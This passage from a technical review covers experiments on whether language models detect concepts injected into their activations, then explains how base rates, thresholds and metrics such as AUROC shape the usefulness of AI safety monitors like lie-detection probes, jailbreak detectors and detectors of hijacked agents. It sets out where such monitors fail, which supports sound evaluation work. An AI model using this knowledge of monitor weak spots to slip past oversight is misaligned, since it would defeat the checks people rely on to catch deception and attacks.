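Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state, but later lost confidence in that reading because the question about the other model had come in a longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a prompt of the same length, "yes" answers fell to a similar level. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, "yes" answers rose considerably but often stayed below the rate for Qwen itself.

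Probabilities in the models' middle layers provide further evidence of detection. Even when the models answered "no", injections often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in these layers by a factor of 10 to 1,000. On unrelated questions, injections lowered the ratio. Because this comparison uses probabilities instead of counted answers, it can detect a push toward "yes" even on questions that almost never get that answer. But the researchers report it only for the unrelated questions, not for the question about hands.

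### Does naming the concept prove detection?

A push towards "yes" alone isn't enough to meet Lindsey's success criterion, because the model also has to name the right concept. But an injected pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has detected anything, so a model pushed towards both "yes" and "bread" could meet the criterion without detecting anything.

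Lederman and Mahowald found several signs that naming depends on this effect. About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Correct guesses came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the detection rate barely changed, but at the later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is.

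Lindsey requires the model to claim it noticed an injection before it writes the injected word, so the model can't infer the injection from having already written "bread". But the injection could still push the model towards saying "yes" and then towards saying "bread". The controls on other questions therefore matter more to Lindsey's result than whether the model names the right word.

### Removing the injection before asking

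An injection that continues while the model is being questioned can affect its answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) therefore injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking the question. Any effect on the answer had to come through the stored results of that earlier processing.

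With a plain description of the experiment, the model's average probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document on how models might access their earlier states raised these figures to 0.8% and 39.9%. If the probabilities are treated as answer rates, d' rises from about 0.1 to 2.2. A lower threshold for saying "yes" would, on its own, have raised false alarms much more, so the document must have increased the injection's effect on the answer.

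On questions with an obvious answer, injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence by itself, because those probabilities were already close to 0 or 100%. Questions of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are more informative because their probabilities started near 50%. An injection that raises "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% adds 4.4 to its log-odds, and the same increase would have taken the opinion questions to about 99%. Their probabilities changed by at most 8 percentage points, so the injections did not raise the log-odds of "yes" equally on all questions.

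The effect could still be a bias toward saying yes that varies with the question. Answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injections.

The model also carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. When it was given a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order, its probabilities often favoured the right number. An injection that pushes the model towards writing "death" does not directly favour the number beside that word. But a lingering trace of the concept could make its place in the list stand out, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results do not show the model monitoring its own state.

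The same document that helped one model lowered Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A figure below 50% means that injections made the model less likely to say "yes".

### Evidence from the circuit

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how the detections arise, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. If an injected pattern worked by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction, reversing the pattern should push the answer towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their patterns, then the reverse of that difference. In 23.3% of the pairs, both versions triggered a detection, which a single direction cannot explain. Lindsey had also found that reversed concept patterns worked about as well as the originals at a higher strength.

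The researchers traced the detections to two groups of internal features. One group promotes the default answer "no". The other responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first, so the model can answer "yes". This mechanism is more specific than a simple push toward "yes", but it does not settle whether the model recognises an injection. If the same features also prevent a "yes" to the question about hands, a disturbance could make the model falsely claim to have hands in the same way.

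The default "no" seems to come from post-training. Gemma's base version claimed a detection in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so it did not discriminate between them. In the open model OLMo, false alarms fell to near zero only after training on preferences between answers, which was also the first stage at which detections exceeded false alarms. An absence of false alarms can therefore result from a trained habit of denial or from good discrimination.

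Removing the internal direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers see this as evidence of an ability that the model normally underuses. The rates after removal give a d' of 1.8. The d' before removal depends on the true false-alarm rate, which may be slightly above the observed 0%. It would be 1.3 if the true rate were 0.5%, and 1.9 if it were 0.1%. A lower threshold for saying yes could therefore account for the whole increase in detections.

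### Eight models that did not tell the difference

The largest negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara set activations to zero, rescaled them, added noise or replaced them with other activations, rather than injecting concepts. Each model had to report whether its computation had changed, on both altered and sham trials.

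Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, AUROC was .5007. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC can be calculated from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA:

AUROC = (1 + H − FA)/2

The models therefore reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often when there had been one.

A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that two conditions are the same, because the test may have been too small to find one. An equivalence test asks instead whether the data rule out any effect larger than some margin, δ. Ferrara tests two hypotheses, that AUROC is at least .5 + δ and that it is at most .5 − δ. Rejecting both places it between the two limits. For a small positive result like this one, the narrowest margin that the data support is:

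δ = (AUROC − .5) + z(1 − α) × SE

Here α is the accepted error rate and SE is the standard error of the AUROC. At an error rate of 5%, the data rule out an advantage of more than 0.11 percentage points. Ferrara's headline margin of 0.15 points is based on a much stricter error rate.

This margin is based on 11,216 pairs from only two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen supplied 7,570 of them. In the separate test of all eight models, Qwen answered "no change" on every trial that produced a usable report. A constant answer gives an AUROC of exactly .5 with no sampling error, whatever the model's internal preference, so the narrow margin partly reflects answers that hardly vary. The eight-model test had only 508 pairs, too few to describe each model with similar precision.

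The margin also doesn't include uncertainty about scoring. Ferrara left out pairs in which either reply was unreadable. Counting unreadable replies as reports of no change moves d' from +0.004 to −0.12, because altered models produced more unreadable replies. Neither value suggests detection, but the choice of scoring rule shifts d' by far more than the sampling error.

### Was there anything to detect?

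A negative result is more convincing if the test can find the ability when it exists, so Ferrara included a positive control, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report one of these interventions. It correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, even though the alterations had not appeared in its training. Its d' of 5.15 is the highest value possible with 100 trials of each kind when counts of zero are replaced with 0.5. The control shows that the procedure can detect a strong signal, but not that its prompt would bring out a weak ability in an untrained model.

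Ferrara also trained probes on the activations of the two main models. At the altered layer, the probes distinguished altered from sham trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At later layers, they made no errors on the 48 test examples. The alteration left a clear trace, as expected from a direct change to the activations, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

Qwen's average confidence in the answer "no change" was lower on altered trials (.62) than on sham trials (.86), and its confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of .647. Ferrara concludes that the alteration affects the model's confidence but not its stated answer. This result needs the same control as a "yes" answer, which is to ask for the model's confidence on an unrelated question, because the alteration may have lowered its confidence in everything. Qwen's AUROC was also the highest of eight, and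 Ferrara did not correct for selecting it.

One of Ferrara's comparison conditions, in which each model received a random disturbance at the same place as the main intervention, complicates the negative result. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of those trials, compared with 6.7% under the main intervention and 4.5% on sham trials. Treating the random disturbance as the signal gives a d' of about 1.4. Ferrara interprets this as a general response to disturbance. That may be right, since the study included no unrelated question to test whether the disturbance made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. But GLM's answers depended on whether its activations had been disturbed, so the finding of no discrimination applies to the main intervention and not to every internal change.

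### How the results fit together

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they altered different models in different ways and compared the answers with different controls.

| Study | Models | Intervention | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | concept added | sham trials, unrelated questions | about 20% detected and named |
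| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | concept added to one sentence | same shift on factual questions | no net signal, but up to 88% located |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | concept added | similar questions with a known "no" | detection exceeds controls at some layers |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | concept added, then removed | questions with different starting rates | strong effect with some prompts |
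| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | mainly Gemma 3 27B | concept added | sham trials, reversed patterns | no single "yes" direction |
| Ferrara | eight models up to 15B | activations removed, rescaled or replaced | sham trials, random disturbance | AUROC .5007 |

Model size may explain part of the pattern, but it cannot explain all of it. The clearest failures on yes-or-no questions come from models with 15 billion parameters or fewer, while the positive results come from models with at least 27 billion or from Claude. However, Llama 3.1 405B detected fewer injections than the smaller Qwen3-235B, and Lindsey found no strong link between general capability and detection among the Claude models other than Opus 4 and 4.1. Post-training also matters, as results from the base versions of Gemma and OLMo show.

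The interventions are hard to compare, even between two studies that both add concepts. Hahami and colleagues scaled every pattern to the same size and injected it into one sentence, while Lindsey kept each pattern's original size and continued the injection through the reply. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so injections of a fixed size may have been too weak to detect in Llama's later layers. Ferrara's interventions mostly remove or distort information, and a model that can detect an added concept may not detect a missing one.

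The prompts also differed, as Ferrara required answers in a fixed machine-readable format. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3-235B. Some of Ferrara's models might therefore have done better with a free-form question, although the trained copy of Qwen handled the fixed format.

The choice of control affects the interpretation most. Untouched runs show only that a model does not claim detections all the time. Unrelated questions can expose a general push towards "yes", as they did in Llama 3.1 8B, but they can miss a push that acts only on strange questions about the model itself. The question about hands tests for that narrower push, and using it as the control cut Qwen3-235B's apparent d' by more than half, but not to zero. Lindsey's published controls for Opus 4.1 test only for a general push, so it is unknown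 how much of its 20% would remain under the stricter comparison.

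## Which threshold is right, and which figure should be reported?

Good controls let researchers measure how well a system discriminates, but they don't determine where an operator should put the threshold. The best threshold depends on how common the target cases are and how bad each kind of error is, and neither d' nor AUROC measures these.

### The threshold with the lowest cost

Suppose a detector observes an amount of evidence x. A "yes" is a mistake if the case lacks the property, and a "no" is a mistake if the case has it. Answering "yes" has the lower expected cost when:

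P(signal | x) × cost of a miss > P(noise | x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities equals the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p). Here p is the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is how much more likely the evidence x is from a signal case than from a noise case. The detector should therefore say "yes" when:

likelihood ratio > β, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

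This rule holds for humps of any shape. If they are normal and equally wide, and x is the distance from the midpoint between them, the likelihood ratio is e^(d'x). It exceeds β when x exceeds ln β/d', which gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d'

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives an equivalent formula, which uses how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection, and how much worse a miss is than a hit. If staff spend time handling correct flags, the gap between a miss and a hit is slightly smaller.

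If a detector has a d' of 2 and the base rate is 1%, (1 − p)/p is 99. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 0.99 and c is almost exactly 0, which gives a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. When a miss is only 10 times as bad, β is 9.9 and c is 1.15, and the hit rate falls to 44% and the false-alarm rate to 1.6%.

The second threshold is strongly biased towards "no" and misses more than half of the cases that have the property. Among 10,000 cases, 100 of which have the property, it produces about 56 misses and 158 false alarms. If each miss counts as 10 false alarms, the weighted total is about 716. The midpoint threshold, which is unbiased, produces only 16 misses but 1,571 false alarms, for a total of 1,730. Never flagging anything would miss all 100 cases, for a total of 1,000, so with this weighting the unbiased threshold is worse than having no detector.

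The best c also changes with d'. If the base rate is the same and a miss still counts as much as 10 false alarms, a detector with a d' of 3 should have a c of 0.76, which gives a hit rate of 77%. An operator who installs a better detector should therefore reconsider the threshold.

For a detector whose score is an accurate probability, the calculation is simpler, because the probability already includes the base rate. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that the best threshold then depends only on the costs:

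threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The default of 0.5 is best only if both errors are equally bad, which is also assumed when classifiers are ranked by accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences, with a share above 50%.

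### What a flag means when cases are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when almost every case is harmless. Suppose a lie detector has a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, as the Apollo probe did after Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold. If one statement in a thousand is a lie, 100,000 statements contain 100 lies. The detector flags 73 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 honest statements, so about 7% of its flags are correct.

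The odds that a flag is correct depend on the base rate and on the ratio of the two rates:

odds = [p/(1 − p)] × (H/FA)

Catching every lie would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 7% to 9%, because the hit rate can rise by little more than a third. Lowering the false-alarm rate can help much more. If the detector's evidence follows normal distributions of equal width, a stricter threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would catch 44% of lies, and 31% of flags would be correct.

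*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect for detectors that check an agent's record of tool calls for signs that an attacker has redirected the agent. In eleven published evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of .879, but at an attack rate of 2%, with a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its flags were correct.

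The proportion of flags that were correct also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the share of harmless sessions resembling attacks changed. If the hit rate was about 80%, the false-alarm rates were roughly 40% and 12%, respectively. An operator who knows the exact base rate can therefore still misjudge how likely a flag is to be correct if the harmless test sessions differ from ordinary traffic.

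A benchmark with equal numbers of positive and negative cases can make large differences in false-alarm rates look small. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that had looked preferable on the benchmark. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 56.5% of the single detector's flags are correct, compared with 12.8% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. If half the images were AI-generated, 99% of the single detector's flags and 94% of the ensemble's would be correct at the same rates.

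The base rate itself is hard to learn from flags. The detector with rates of 73% and 1% flags 1.07% of all statements, more than ten times the true share of lies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies a standard correction:

base rate = (share flagged − FA) / (H − FA)

This recovers the true 0.1% if the operator knows both rates exactly. But if the operator believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate rises to 0.24%. When cases are rare, a person may need to check a random sample of unflagged cases as well as flagged ones.

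### A high AUROC with a useless threshold

Because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, two very different detectors can have the same value. Suppose one detector scores every attack above 94% of harmless prompts and below the other 6%. A second detector scores 88% of attacks above every harmless prompt, and the remaining 12% have the same distribution of scores as harmless prompts. Both have an AUROC of .94. If the operator allows 5% false alarms, the first detector catches no attacks and the second catches 89%.

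Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a real case close to the first. They tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, on four models and twelve families of attack. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of .942 for one family. It caught only .114 of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of .054, but all of them at .076. Equal-variance normal distributions with that AUROC would give a hit rate of about .73 at the first false-alarm rate.

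The two false-alarm rates correspond to 27 and 38 of 500 harmless prompts, so moving the threshold past the scores of just 11 prompts changes the result from near-failure to complete success. The attacks in this family all repeated one request with different endings, which might explain why their scores were so close together. But when Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 attacks of the same form from different requests, the hit rate was again low, at .112.

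A threshold can also fail because the harmless prompts used to set it were unlike real ones. The researchers first set MTK's threshold to allow 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across models. For Llama-2, the false-alarm rate was 23.6% and the average hit rate over the twelve families was 96.5%. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts reduced false alarms to 5.4% and the average hit rate to 57.0%. Reporting the 96.5% hit rate with the intended 5% false-alarm rate would greatly overstate the detector's performance.

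At a limit of 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average for any model, although their average AUROC reached .962.

### Five measures side by side

The table applies five common measures to the detector with a d' of 2 at a base rate of 1%, first with its threshold at the midpoint and then with a c of +1.15.

| Measure | c = 0 | c = +1.15 | Blind to | Decision it serves |
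|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | .92 | .92 | threshold, costs, base rate, shape of the curve at low false-alarm rates | comparing detectors whose users will set their own thresholds |
| d' | 2.0 | 2.0 | threshold, costs, base rate, unequal widths | checking whether a change affected discrimination or only bias |
| Balanced accuracy | .84 | .71 | base rate, actual costs | choosing a threshold when a miss costs (1 − p)/p false alarms |
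| F1 | .10 | .29 | correct rejections, actual costs | searching for positive cases at a known base rate |
| Hit rate at 1% false alarms | .37 | .37 | base rate, all other thresholds | choosing a detector under a fixed limit on false alarms |

Balanced accuracy is higher at the midpoint, and F1 is higher at the stricter threshold. The stricter threshold is better if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, and the midpoint is better if a miss is as bad as 100. Neither measure accounts for this difference, so choosing by either one gives the wrong threshold in one of these cases.

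### Threshold-free figures or operating points?

Researchers disagree about whether to summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds, as AUROC does, or report it at one. Supporters of a threshold-free figure argue that changing a threshold is much easier than improving discrimination. A benchmark's developers also rarely know how much each kind of error matters to the people using the results, or what base rates they face. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, AUROC allows comparisons between test sets with different shares of positive cases, though it does not measure whether a detector's probabilities are accurate.

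A single operating point also does not determine AUROC, because many ROC curves can pass through it. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) discusses a hit rate of 80% with a false-alarm rate of 25%. If the curve can take any rising shape, its AUROC could be anywhere from .60 to .95.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that verify citations, adds that a ranking of tools carries over to any base rate. This holds when tools are ranked by the share of their flags that are correct. At a base rate of 2%, that share would be only 4.0% for GPT-5.1, but a tool with a higher ratio of hits to false alarms would have a larger share at every base rate. Rankings by accuracy or total cost can reverse as the base rate changes, as the accuracy ranking did for Models A and B.

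Supporters of operating points reply that AUROC gives weight to false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. Flores and colleagues cite Hand's further objection that AUROC weights the thresholds by the model's own distribution of scores. Comparing two models by AUROC can therefore mean scoring them under different trade-offs between misses and false alarms that nobody chose.

Reporting an operating point also lets people subject to a detector know what to expect. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, consider a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of authors who break the conference's rules on AI use, with 1% false alarms. If 5% of authors break the rules, the detector flags 800 violators and 190 compliant authors. If 1% do, it flags 160 violators and 198 compliant authors, although its AUROC is the same. Diaz-Rodriguez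 and Jia argue that a conference should set the maximum false-alarm rate it will accept before it sees any cases.

An operator can convert limits on errors into a minimum level of discrimination (d'). *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, sets a maximum miss rate of 25% and requires at least 70% of flags to be correct at a base rate of 8%. At a hit rate of 75%, meeting both limits requires a false-alarm rate of at most about 2.8%, and therefore a d' of about 2.6. No tested model met both limits.

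AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds, while an operating point measures performance at one. The case for reporting operating points is stronger when a safety monitor has to find rare events, because most of the area under the curve then comes from thresholds that would flag more cases than reviewers could check. AUROC is still useful for finding out whether a low hit rate comes from poor ranking.

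When the costs are only partly known, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost of errors over a plausible range of cost ratios. Publishing each case's score and label would let readers calculate any of these figures.

### What a report needs

- Both rates, with the number of cases behind each. "27 of 500" tells readers more than "5%".
- The source of the controls and how they differ from the positive cases. In *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe*, a probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to .50 when the researcher removed a single tag from the prompts.
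- How the researchers set the threshold, and on which data. *CLSGen* (2026) gives F1 both at the default of 0.5 and at a threshold tuned on separate development data. If the threshold was meant to limit false alarms, the report should also give the rate it produced on new harmless cases.
- The assumed base rate and where it comes from. *PreAct-Bench* states that its 8% is the rate of malicious user queries, which stands in for the unknown rate of misbehaviour by models.
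- Intervals for both rates and for any figure calculated from them. Five false alarms in 500 harmless cases give a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. With a hit rate of 73% and one real case in a thousand, the share of correct flags could then be anywhere from 3% to 18%.
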